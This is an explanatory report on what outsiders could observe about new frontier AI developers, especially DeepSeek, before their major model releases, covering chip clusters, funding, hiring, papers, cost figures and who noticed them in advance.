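# How Visible New Frontier AI Developers Were Before Their First Major Models

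## What can outsiders see before a new AI developer releases its first major model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies can build one. Since 2021 several new organisations have tried to join them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded that year, succeeded. Elon Musk's company xAI, Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, also succeeded to different degrees. Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, raised a lot of money and then lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab raised billions of dollars before either had shown a model of its own. SSI's best-known founder, Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab's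 best-known founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer.

All of these developers had to hire people, raise money and get computing power before they could release anything, and some of that activity was public. How much outsiders could have learned from it matters to governments, which can test a developer's models or hold it to safety rules only if they know that it exists and roughly how far along it is.

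### Terms

Researchers define the frontier differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for "particularly capable general-purpose AI" without defining it further. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no threshold for model size or compute, because the frontier moves. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, needed a rule they could apply to a database, so they counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute rule is easy to check, but it would leave out a developer that got strong results from modest hardware, and such developers are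 the most likely to surprise people. From here on, frontier means the capability level of the best models available at a given date.

An entrant is an organisation setting out for the first time to build general-purpose models near the frontier. Its first own model is the first it trained itself and made public. Its competitive model is the first that comes close to the frontier of its day. The table of lead times in a later section uses a fixed rule for how close a model must be. A signal is a fact outsiders can observe that suggests an organisation is preparing to train large models. Lead time runs from the first public signal to the release of a given model, so an entrant can have a short lead time to its first own model and a long one to its competitive model.

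Two practices make it unclear whether a developer trained a model itself. The first is building on a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when they are open, anyone can download them and run and modify the model "in unrestricted ways" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). An entrant can train such a model a little further and have its own version to show within weeks. The second is distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Either practice can reduce the hardware an entrant needs, and so the traces that hardware would leave.

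### What a training run needs, and what it leaves behind

Pre-training, the most compute-intensive stage of building a model, is when the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. It requires chips, money to pay for them, people who have done it before, and the data. Outsiders may see signs of each.

| Signal | What it points to | Who can usually see it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
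| Chip orders | Computing power | Suppliers and customs officials; the public if someone announces the deal | Whether the chips will train a new model or run an old one |
| Data-centre permits and building work | Computing power | Anyone with a permit database or satellite images | Who rents the chips inside |
| Company registrations | Intent and corporate links | Anyone who reads the local register | Scale |
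| Funding rounds | Money for chips and salaries | The public, once the company or an investor talks | Whether the money will buy a strong model |
| Job advertisements | The kind of work under way | Anyone who looks while the advert is up | Whether a good candidate accepts |
| Departures from other labs | Experience | Colleagues, then the press | What the person will build |
| Papers and code | Technical skill | Anyone able to judge them | What the researchers keep back |
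| Datasets and web crawling | Training data | Website operators; the public if the developer releases the data | The size and quality of the private remainder |

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of it, research staff (including their equity) 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. The price of the hardware matters more for visibility than the cost of the training run. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's amortised cost, which covers energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, at $40 million, and the cost of buying that hardware at $800 million. An entrant that buys its hardware needs the larger sum before training starts, and has to raise it from investors unless it has a rich parent company. An entrant that rents pays by the hour, and estimates based on public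 cloud prices were about twice the amortised ones on average. The chip order, building and permit are then all in the landlord's name. These figures run to the end of 2023. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and extrapolating that trend would put the largest run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The size of a cluster sets both what it can train and how much electricity it draws. Roughly,

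training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to identify from its power use alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute surveys AI data centres, rates the H100 at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier training runs are thought to use. At that rate, the cluster could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and real runs reach only part of the peak. It would draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI. The same survey cites an earlier estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which it considers a likely undercount. Paper mills, smelters and large hospital campuses draw steady power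 too, and monitoring the grid requires the utility's cooperation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which makes it much easier to detect.

Epoch AI's survey is the best public demonstration of how much an outsider can find out. Its researchers hear of a site from the news, a company statement, a social media post or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. They tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity, sometimes with blueprints. The researchers estimate how much power the computers use from the number and type of cooling units, and then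 use that figure to work out the likely chips. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook the type of cooling, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They estimate that four in five of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

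The method is poorly suited to spotting entrants. Epoch AI acknowledges that it often cannot tell who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent from cloud providers on secret terms. It estimates that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%, and it is most likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it provides little information about the clusters where the older entrants trained their first models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that its previous list of GPU clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has its own data-centre model but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

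Governments can see more than other outsiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists infrared images, which show heat from the chips, and customs records of component shipments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of firms that supply data centres. Both papers are about states that might hide a cluster from a treaty partner. A start-up has less reason to hide its chips and usually some reason to publicise them, so a press release may reveal them long before anyone studies a satellite image. The 2025 paper also warns that developers can spread training over many small clusters, which weakens every method that relies on finding one large building.

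Famous people are harder to conceal than chips. When well-known staff leave large AI companies to found a start-up, the press usually reports the resignation before the new company has a name. It calls the well-funded research start-ups that such former staff have founded since about 2024 "neolabs". *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, October 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs in two years, with $23 billion between them. Slightly more than half had published any code, and fewer than 35% had something to sell. A founder's reputation does not supply the other things a frontier model needs, which Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists as massive compute, access to data and tolerance for long losses.

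When nobody well known has joined a new developer, outsiders can learn more about it from company records and job advertisements. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, a study of Chinese corporate records, dates DeepSeek's registrations in Beijing and Hangzhou to May and June 2023. A 2024 DeepSeek job advertisement offered recruits "top GPU cluster computing power support". Data collection is the hardest activity for outsiders to see. Developers gather much of their data with crawlers, programs that collect text from websites. A site's owner can see a crawler's visits in the server logs but cannot tell what it has collected elsewhere.

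### Public, noticed, understood

After a surprise, someone generally says the information was there all along. This can mean that a fact was public, that someone noticed it, or that someone drew the right conclusion from it, and each claim needs different evidence. A dated document that an outsider could have obtained at the time is enough to show that the fact was public. Showing that someone noticed it requires a dated record by an outside observer who saw that it mattered. Showing that someone drew the right conclusion requires a statement, made before the model came out, that this organisation would get near the frontier, and ideally by when.

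DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025, is the familiar example. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that "the signs were there, if one knew where to look". Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023, and SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised. Some people had noticed the public information, but any conclusions they drew either did not reach the officials or did not persuade them.

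SSI, by contrast, was well known in the industry, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, but outsiders had almost nothing by which to judge its work. In two years it published no research, and its website held little beyond a mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. In late August 2026 a partner at one of SSI's investors hinted at an important new model without naming its maker, and observers inferred from rumours that he probably meant SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the same week that the company had raised $7 billion and that its product was still a mystery.

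The public record is also most likely to mislead at the "noticed" level, because much of the noticing happens in private. For example, SemiAnalysis has paying clients, and intelligence agencies classify their work. A missing public record is therefore weak evidence that nobody noticed a developer. The Cipher Brief cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, which shows that they knew of it but shows very little about what they thought of it.

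### The trouble with looking back

The Jamestown Foundation's study looks for signs that should have alerted people to DeepSeek. One is that a company owned by DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, held the Chinese state's "high-tech enterprise" designation in 2020 and again in 2023. According to a note in the study, 8,463 firms in the same province, Zhejiang, held that designation in 2020, and 13,191 held it in 2023.

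What a signal is worth to a forecaster depends on a comparison:

odds of success after the signal = odds before × (share of successes that showed the signal ÷ share of failures that showed it).

Studying a single success doesn't show how common the designation was among other would-be AI developers. If most of those in Zhejiang held it, it is almost useless to a forecaster. Combining indicators seems to help, since probably few of the 13,191 firms with the designation had also put over a billion yuan into GPU clusters by 2021, as High-Flyer had. But then nearly all the predictive value comes from the clusters. In response to the objection that DeepSeek was too hard to pick out among so many firms, The Cipher Brief argues that analysts could have started from policy, since Hangzhou ran the country's largest scheme of subsidies for computing. Hangzhou had also awarded a separate label for innovative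 smaller firms to more than 1,200 companies, so starting there would have narrowed the search but still left many candidates.

The dates of early signals can also be unreliable. The Jamestown Foundation lists DeepSeek's Beijing company among the drafters of a national data-security standard and dates the source to March 2023, two months before the date it gives for the company's founding. Perhaps officials added the name later, or one of the dates is wrong. In either case, what now looks like an early signal may not have looked like one at the time. People also choose the first signal after they know the company succeeded. Searching far enough into its past will turn up an earlier one, which lengthens the lead time without improving the warning.

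The evidence also depends on which companies are studied. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) is useful because it follows 14 leading start-ups, most of them model developers, that its analysts listed in early 2024, before the outcomes were known. Two years later, nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Of the ten that had raised the most money, three had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or been hollowed out. The analysts name xAI among the newcomers that have since overtaken the old leaders. Anyone who had used the list as a forecast would have been wrong about most of the companies on it and would have missed xAI. Valuation is a crude measure of the capability of a company's models, as S&P Global partly acknowledges, but histories of the winners contain no comparable count of companies that stalled.

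The following sections cover developers with different outcomes. DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, Anthropic and the Technology Innovation Institute all released models that the field took seriously. Inflection AI represents the companies that raised a lot of money and dropped out. SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are included because labs that have not released a model are still informative. SSI started in June 2024, so its lead time was at least two years by late August 2026. Leaving such labs out would make the typical entrant look faster than it is.

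The mix still cannot yield a success rate, because there is no agreed list of entrants to sample from. The Economist counts 29 neolabs and $23 billion over two years, while the investment firm Radical Ventures, in *The Rise of the NeoLab*, counts more than 40 and $40 billion over three. Both lists probably omit companies that hired engineers but folded before any journalist heard of them.

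## What did High-Flyer and DeepSeek reveal before V3 and R1?

DeepSeek's record starts years before the company was founded, because its parent, the fund High-Flyer, chooses its trades with AI models. Liang Wenfeng, who now runs DeepSeek, co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. In May 2023 he gave his first public interview in more than a decade of business, to Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Much of what outsiders could know about the early years comes from that interview, published as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023).

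### The hedge fund's clusters, 2015 to 2022

By Liang's account, High-Flyer had 100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models) in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. It kept them in a commercial data centre until they outgrew it, then built its own server room. In January 2025 the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista used High-Flyer's website and its posts on the messaging app WeChat to date its two large clusters. Fire-Flyer 1 had 1,100 GPUs, cost 200 million yuan (about $28 million) and started work in 2020. Fire-Flyer 2 had around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, cost 1 billion yuan (about $138 million) and was complete a year later. Baptista says the first cluster used A100s too, but that may be wrong, since Waves put High-Flyer among the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get an A100, in 2021. Either way, High-Flyer bought its A100s well before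 September 2022, when the United States banned their export to China.

In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek described the second cluster in detail and measured each A100 at 220 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so on paper a hedge fund already owned a machine in the class OpenAI needed for it in 2021. No real training run gets close to full speed, and High-Flyer had wired the cluster as two halves with only a few links between them, which makes a single run across the whole machine harder. Still, anyone who knew the number of chips could have made this calculation from Nvidia's published specifications.

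Outside observers would have needed to hear about the chips from High-Flyer, because they could have learned little from the building itself. It held about 1,250 servers, each with eight GPUs and drawing 2,500 watts, for a total of roughly 3 megawatts before storage and cooling. Even a cluster drawing three times as much power is hard to distinguish from a hospital or paper mill.

High-Flyer disclosed some information about its clusters, describing them on its website and, in 2022, sending researchers to an Nvidia conference to explain how they got the most out of the second one. The website also had application forms for outside scientists who wanted to use the machines, although the Jamestown Foundation checked that page only in February 2025. It is less clear how outsiders would have interpreted this in 2022. Many people assumed that a trading firm wanted GPUs to predict prices. Liang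 told Waves that for pure trading "just a few cards would be enough", and that the firm also did a lot of research outside investing. A careful observer could have noticed that the cluster was far too big for the trading business.

A business partner told the Financial Times that, when they first met, Liang was "talking about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models", and that nobody took him seriously. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) relayed the story in January 2025, a week after R1 came out. The partner's account is good evidence of Liang's intentions, but outsiders could not have read it before the release.

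### Announcement, registration and an interview, 2023

In April 2023, High-Flyer announced in a WeChat post that it would concentrate its resources on a new, independent research group to "explore the essence of AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. 于 dates the post to 11 April, while Xu (2023), in *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*, dates it to 14 April. The Chinese financial news service Yicai Global published Xu's article in English on 17 April, so people who couldn't read Chinese could have learned of the plan within a week.

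The article's headline, however, was about the managing director's denial of rumours that High-Flyer would hand its trading to an AI and sack its fund managers. Further down, an unnamed source at the company told Xu that it planned "totally independent research of large models" with no connection to finance. The statement itself claimed that High-Flyer had spent most of its revenue on AI for years and had built leading AI hardware, but Xu did not report how many chips it had.

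The company registrations in Beijing and Hangzhou followed within a few months, though some accounts date the Hangzhou one to 17 July instead of June. They revealed little beyond a legal name. The Waves interview, published on 23 May, was far more informative and gave the chip counts and cost of both clusters. For context, Waves cited a report in the Chinese magazine Caijing that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs. It also noted that people in the industry commonly treated 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch.

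Liang was just as open about his aims. He said DeepSeek would build general models, starting with language, and would not make applications. It would replicate GPT-4, study what was still mysterious about it, and publish most of its results. High-Flyer would fund the work because venture capital firms wanted quicker returns than research could offer. Liang thought his computing power and engineers already gave him half of what he needed. He also expected both start-ups and large companies to have their own language models by the following year.

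By the end of May 2023, an outsider who read Chinese could find evidence of High-Flyer's chips, its money and its intention to train a model. Liang said nothing about data in the interview, and his stated preference for hiring beginners would have lowered most readers' estimate of his chances.

On 3 November 2023, the Chinese portal Sina Finance reported that High-Flyer's AI arm had taken a 2,000-square-metre research office in Beijing, at the same address as Google, Intel and Alibaba's software business. At ten square metres per desk, the office would hold about 200 people. DeepSeek released its first model the same week.

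### The models and what each one disclosed

DeepSeek released models quickly from then on, nearly all of them with open weights and a technical paper.

| Date | Release | What was new to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepSeek-Coder | First own model, for programming, at up to 33 billion parameters |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek LLM | General-purpose model at up to 67 billion parameters |
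| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | A 16-billion-parameter test of a cheaper design |
| May 2024 | V2 | That design at scale, at a very low price |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | A stated aim of matching closed models at code |
| August 2024 | Fire-Flyer paper | Engineering of the 2021 cluster |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | First reasoning model, as a preview |
| December 2024 | V3 | Chip count and computing time for one training run |
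| January 2025 | R1 | Full reasoning model, with open weights |

Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and their number is a rough guide to its size.

*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first model, describes training on clusters of A100s and of H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down so that it could legally sell it in China. The paper gives no number for either chip, but from January 2024 readers of its section on computing could tell that the company had more chips than the 10,000 A100s in the Waves interview. It also reports training each model from scratch rather than retraining another developer's open model.

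Their test results showed that DeepSeek, seven months after the company was announced, was clearly behind the frontier but ahead of the other open models it tested. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the largest Coder model solved 79.3% of the Python tasks, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and 84.1% for GPT-4. The researchers also collected 180 newer problems from LeetCode, a programming contest site, because the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The model solved 27.8% of these, and GPT-4-Turbo solved 40.6%. Guo and colleagues called the remaining gap substantial and warned that even some of the LeetCode problems might have leaked into the training data.

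DeepSeekMoE switched to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few parts of the network, the "experts", so a large model needs much less computation per token. An and colleagues later published training speeds for the 16-billion-parameter version on Fire-Flyer 2, which indicate how much room DeepSeek had to experiment. A training step on 640 GPUs covered 4,608 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 19 million tokens, and took 6.5 seconds. Guo and colleagues had trained their Coder models on 2 trillion tokens. At the measured speed, a model like DeepSeekMoE could train on that many in about eight days, using a sixteenth of the cluster. DeepSeek could therefore have tried many designs of this size at once, which may explain its rapid progress better than any single large run does.

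V2 made DeepSeek well known in China. Besides the mixture of experts, it had a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the earlier ones. A model normally keeps a large record of those earlier words in memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compressed this record to 5–13% of its usual size, according to the July 2024 Waves interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of GPT-4 Turbo. The start-up Zhipu cut one of its prices within five days. ByteDance then cut the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said that he had not expected this and that he was still making a small profit.

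If DeepSeek could sell V2 at a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price without a loss, it had found a cheaper way to run a model. Selling below cost would have shown only that it had money. Outsiders couldn't see DeepSeek's accounts, but the weights and paper were public, so anyone with suitable hardware could run V2 and measure what it cost.

In the July interview, Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the leading foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice again because they used data less efficiently, four times in all. DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps. He said money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He named three bets on the way to AGI, which were mathematics and code, models that handle more than text, and language itself. He put mathematics and code first because answers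 in those fields can be checked and a system could reach a high level by teaching itself. Six months later, DeepSeek used essentially that approach for R1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, largely by rewarding it for correct solutions. The interview had been published in Chinese, and ChinaTalk's English version came out only in late November 2024, after R1-Lite-Preview.

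The titles became bolder over the same months. The subtitle of *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) is "Breaking the Barrier of Closed-Source Models in Code Intelligence". The Fire-Flyer paper of August was mostly about saving money. An and colleagues had used plug-in card versions of the A100, which are slower than the versions in Nvidia's DGX servers, and had written software to make up for some of the loss. They got about 80% of the performance for half the cost. They also announced that their next cluster would be designed for training mixture-of-experts models. However, they gave details only about a machine from 2021 and did not discuss the newer chips, which mattered more by then.

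R1-Lite-Preview, released in November 2024, was the last sign of DeepSeek's progress before V3 and R1. ChinaTalk reported that it beat o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on multiple reasoning benchmarks. V3 followed in the last week of December, with a 53-page technical report.

### Hiring

Liang told Waves that he began hiring for the project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. The initial team was in place by May 2023, with some staff on loan from High-Flyer. Hiring began about four months before High-Flyer announced anything, so job advertisements from that winter, if any survive, could be the earliest sign of the project. The earliest advertisement the Jamestown Foundation cites is from September 2024.

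DeepSeek filled most of its core technical jobs with new graduates or people one or two years out of university, and in July 2024 Liang Wenfeng said that nobody on the V2 team had come back to China from overseas. Journalists watching for departures from OpenAI or Google would therefore have found nothing. Ma, again relaying the Financial Times, reported that DeepSeek's pay matched ByteDance's, which might have been a clue, but outsiders don't usually see salaries.

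The papers were a better source because they listed their authors. The paper by Guo and colleagues has 13 authors and the one by An and colleagues has 52. Five names appear on both, leaving 60 people, of whom 59 gave DeepSeek as an affiliation. That sets a minimum for the company's size by August 2024. A recruitment site put the Beijing company at 100 to 499 employees, but the Jamestown Foundation looked at the site only after R1. Liang is an author of both papers, which fits DeepSeek researchers' description of him as a boss who still does research.

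In April 2025, after R1's release, Amy Zegart and a co-author at Stanford University's Hoover Institution published a study tracing the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent some time in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. The findings confirm what Liang had told Waves. Most of the five papers were out before January 2025, so a patient reader could have learned much of this from public author lists by then.

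### Data, and the charge of distillation

DeepSeek was fairly forthcoming about the data for its Coder models. Guo and colleagues copied public projects from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and kept those dating from before February 2023. Filtering removed about two-thirds of the data by volume, leaving 798 gigabytes in 603 million files and 87 programming languages. The cut-off is two months before the April announcement, but the team could have copied the projects later, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek was gathering data before the announcement. GitHub might have noticed the copying as it happened, but for everyone else the paper was the first evidence of it.

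Whether DeepSeek deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models is disputed. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid when the aim is to build a competitor. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published its findings. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

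These accounts can both be partly true. Text from ChatGPT was all over the web by 2024, and any developer with a large crawler would have picked some up. Paid queries in bulk would have been deliberate. Distillation also can't explain everything DeepSeek did. It doesn't account for V2's design, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so anyone copying o1 would have got only its answers and a summary of its reasoning.

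Only the company that runs an interface can see who is querying it and how much. If the reports are right, two American companies had evidence about DeepSeek's methods in the autumn of 2024, a few months before R1, that no government or independent analyst could have collected alone. The companies still could have learned little from it about how good the next model would be.

### How many chips?

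DeepSeek has never published its total number of chips. As of January 2025, it had disclosed 10,000 A100s from 2021, an unstated number of H800s, and the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3. According to Baptista, it also said publicly that it had used H20s, a still weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted the H800 in October 2023.

The most quoted figure is much larger. ChinaTalk reported in November 2024 that Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, had a best guess of upwards of "50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, which are very different chips. An H800 can do as much arithmetic as an H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. An H20 can do about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100.

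Later accounts gave the number without that qualification. In late January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the television channel CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because they broke the export rules. Baptista noted that Wang gave no evidence. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an analysis for Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, gives the figure as 50,000 H800s and treats it as something the company had reported. It prices them at $50 million, or $1,000 each, right after pricing the older A100s at about $8,000 each, so one of those numbers must be a mistake. An unnamed source at an AI company gave the magazine Wired a figure of about 50,000, and it is impossible to tell whether the source estimated this independently or repeated Patel's figure.

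At the end of January 2025, SemiAnalysis published a breakdown that included about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and orders for many more H20s. It rejected the claim of 50,000 H100s. If the breakdown is roughly right, total computing power was several times what DeepSeek had acknowledged, but well below what Wang's version implied. The Jamestown Foundation cites an industry estimate of $1.6 billion for servers, which comes from the same body of work. It also cites a Chinese newspaper's July 2024 report that High-Flyer's initial investment in DeepSeek may have been 3 billion yuan ($410 million). That report came out half a year before R1 and already conflicted with the picture of a tiny budget.

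The V3 training run is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had, because the company could have used a rented or borrowed 2,048-chip cluster or a small part of a huge fleet. The better, though indirect, argument for a larger fleet is that DeepSeek was running experiments, training several lines of models and serving customers at the same time. Liang also kept naming chips as his bottleneck, but a company can be short of chips however many it has.

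### What the $5.576 million paid for

The famous cost figure comes from the V3 report, and the arithmetic is simple:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million.

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The total is equivalent to 2,048 chips running for 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek didn't claim to have paid it.

The sum covers pre-training V3, extending the length of text it could handle, and training it to be a usable assistant. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the data centre. Mok reports that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the true total could be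 much higher for these reasons. Unnamed experts told Reuters that DeepSeek could have spent more than $1 billion on chips for the earlier stages.

Those criticisms don't show that the $5.576 million is false. Mok found no substantive evidence against it and thought that DeepSeek had picked the accounting method that made it look most economical. The problems came mostly from comparing the figure with others. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, compared it with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and other commentators compared it with American companies' spending on whole data centres. OpenAI has not published a training cost for GPT-4o, so the $78 million must be an estimate. The comparison with data-centre budgets is not valid at all. Training cost figures also depend heavily on the accounting method. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues' figure for buying the hardware is 20 times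 their figure for the share of its value used up during training.

The number was also not the cost of R1, although many reports in January 2025 said it was. DeepSeek first gave a figure for R1 in the *Nature* paper, which put the cost of the extra training on top of V3 at $294,000.

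## Who noticed DeepSeek, and why were markets and governments still surprised?

People outside DeepSeek had been writing about it for 21 months when R1 came out. Chinese business journalists were first, reporting on High-Flyer's plans and chips in April and May 2023. Observers abroad started writing about it once there were models to try. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reviewed DeepSeek's first general-purpose model (*Import AI 356*, 2024) and V2 (*Import AI 372*, 2024). Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, covered V2 for SemiAnalysis the day after its release.

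The Financial Times published a piece on High-Flyer's AI work on 9 June 2024, according to the references in *High Flyer*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke wrote about DeepSeek-Coder-V2 the same month. Angelo Calvello, a consultant, later collected her article and several other early mentions for an opinion piece in Institutional Investor. The first two posts on ChinaTalk's DeepSeek page date from 27 November and 9 December 2024.

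| Date | Observer | Claim about DeepSeek | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Xu, for Yicai Global | High-Flyer plans independent research on large models | None about its chances |
| May 2023 | 于, for Waves | High-Flyer has about 10,000 A100s and wants to replicate GPT-4 | High-Flyer is an AI giant that few people see |
| 15 January 2024 | Clark | The 67-billion-parameter model beats Meta's Llama 2 70B on most tests and is a distant second to GPT-4 on three others | Many teams around the world can now build such a model |
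| 7 May 2024 | Patel and Nishball | V2 is better than Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run | Chinese companies are "now competitive" |
| 13 May 2024 | Clark | V2 is very good, and its team deeply understands the infrastructure for training | Chinese AI models will matter as Chinese electric cars and drones do |
| June 2024 | Financial Times and Bloomberg | DeepSeek's models rank with the best and cost far less | High-Flyer is an AI "pioneer" (Financial Times headline) |
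| June 2024 | A Reddit user | DeepSeek makes one of the best open-source coding models | None |
| 27 November 2024 | ChinaTalk | The reasoning preview beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks | DeepSeek is "the Chinese AI lab to watch" |

Patel and Nishball had the most to say about cost. DeepSeek had claimed that a server with eight H800s could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second with V2, or 180 million an hour, which would have brought in $50.40 at DeepSeek's prices. Renting such a server in China cost about $15 an hour, so DeepSeek could in theory keep 70% of its revenue. This assumes that the server is always busy and that DeepSeek had reported its speed honestly, but even at 30% of the claimed speed, revenue would still have covered the rent.

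They also put V2's training compute at a twentieth of GPT-4's, for a model "not so far off in performance". Readers could check the compute from two numbers in DeepSeek's paper. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens and then by six:

6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 20 times that. The passage was in the free part of the article, so the news that a Chinese company could train a good model cheaply was available in English more than eight months before it upset the stock market.

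In his first review, Clark noticed DeepSeek without singling it out. He thought the model was really good, and concluded that language models had become a widely understood technology, which made any one new team less remarkable. By May he was impressed by the team itself, writing that DeepSeek had hired some of the "inscrutable wizards" who understand CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult software for programming its chips. The Cipher Brief reports that many of the leading American developers professed surprise in January 2025, but Clark, a co-founder of one of them, had been writing about DeepSeek for a year.

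None of these observers forecast when DeepSeek would match the best American models. ChinaTalk came closest, but it published after the preview had already matched o1 on some tests. Calvello credits an obscure blog with predicting DeepSeek's abilities in mid-2024. But the prediction he quotes, that DeepSeek would "play a crucial role in shaping the future of AI", is too vague for anyone to have acted on.

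### January 2025

DeepSeek released an app for the general public on 15 January 2025 and R1 five days later, according to Liu (2025), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, put the loss across US stocks at over $1 trillion.

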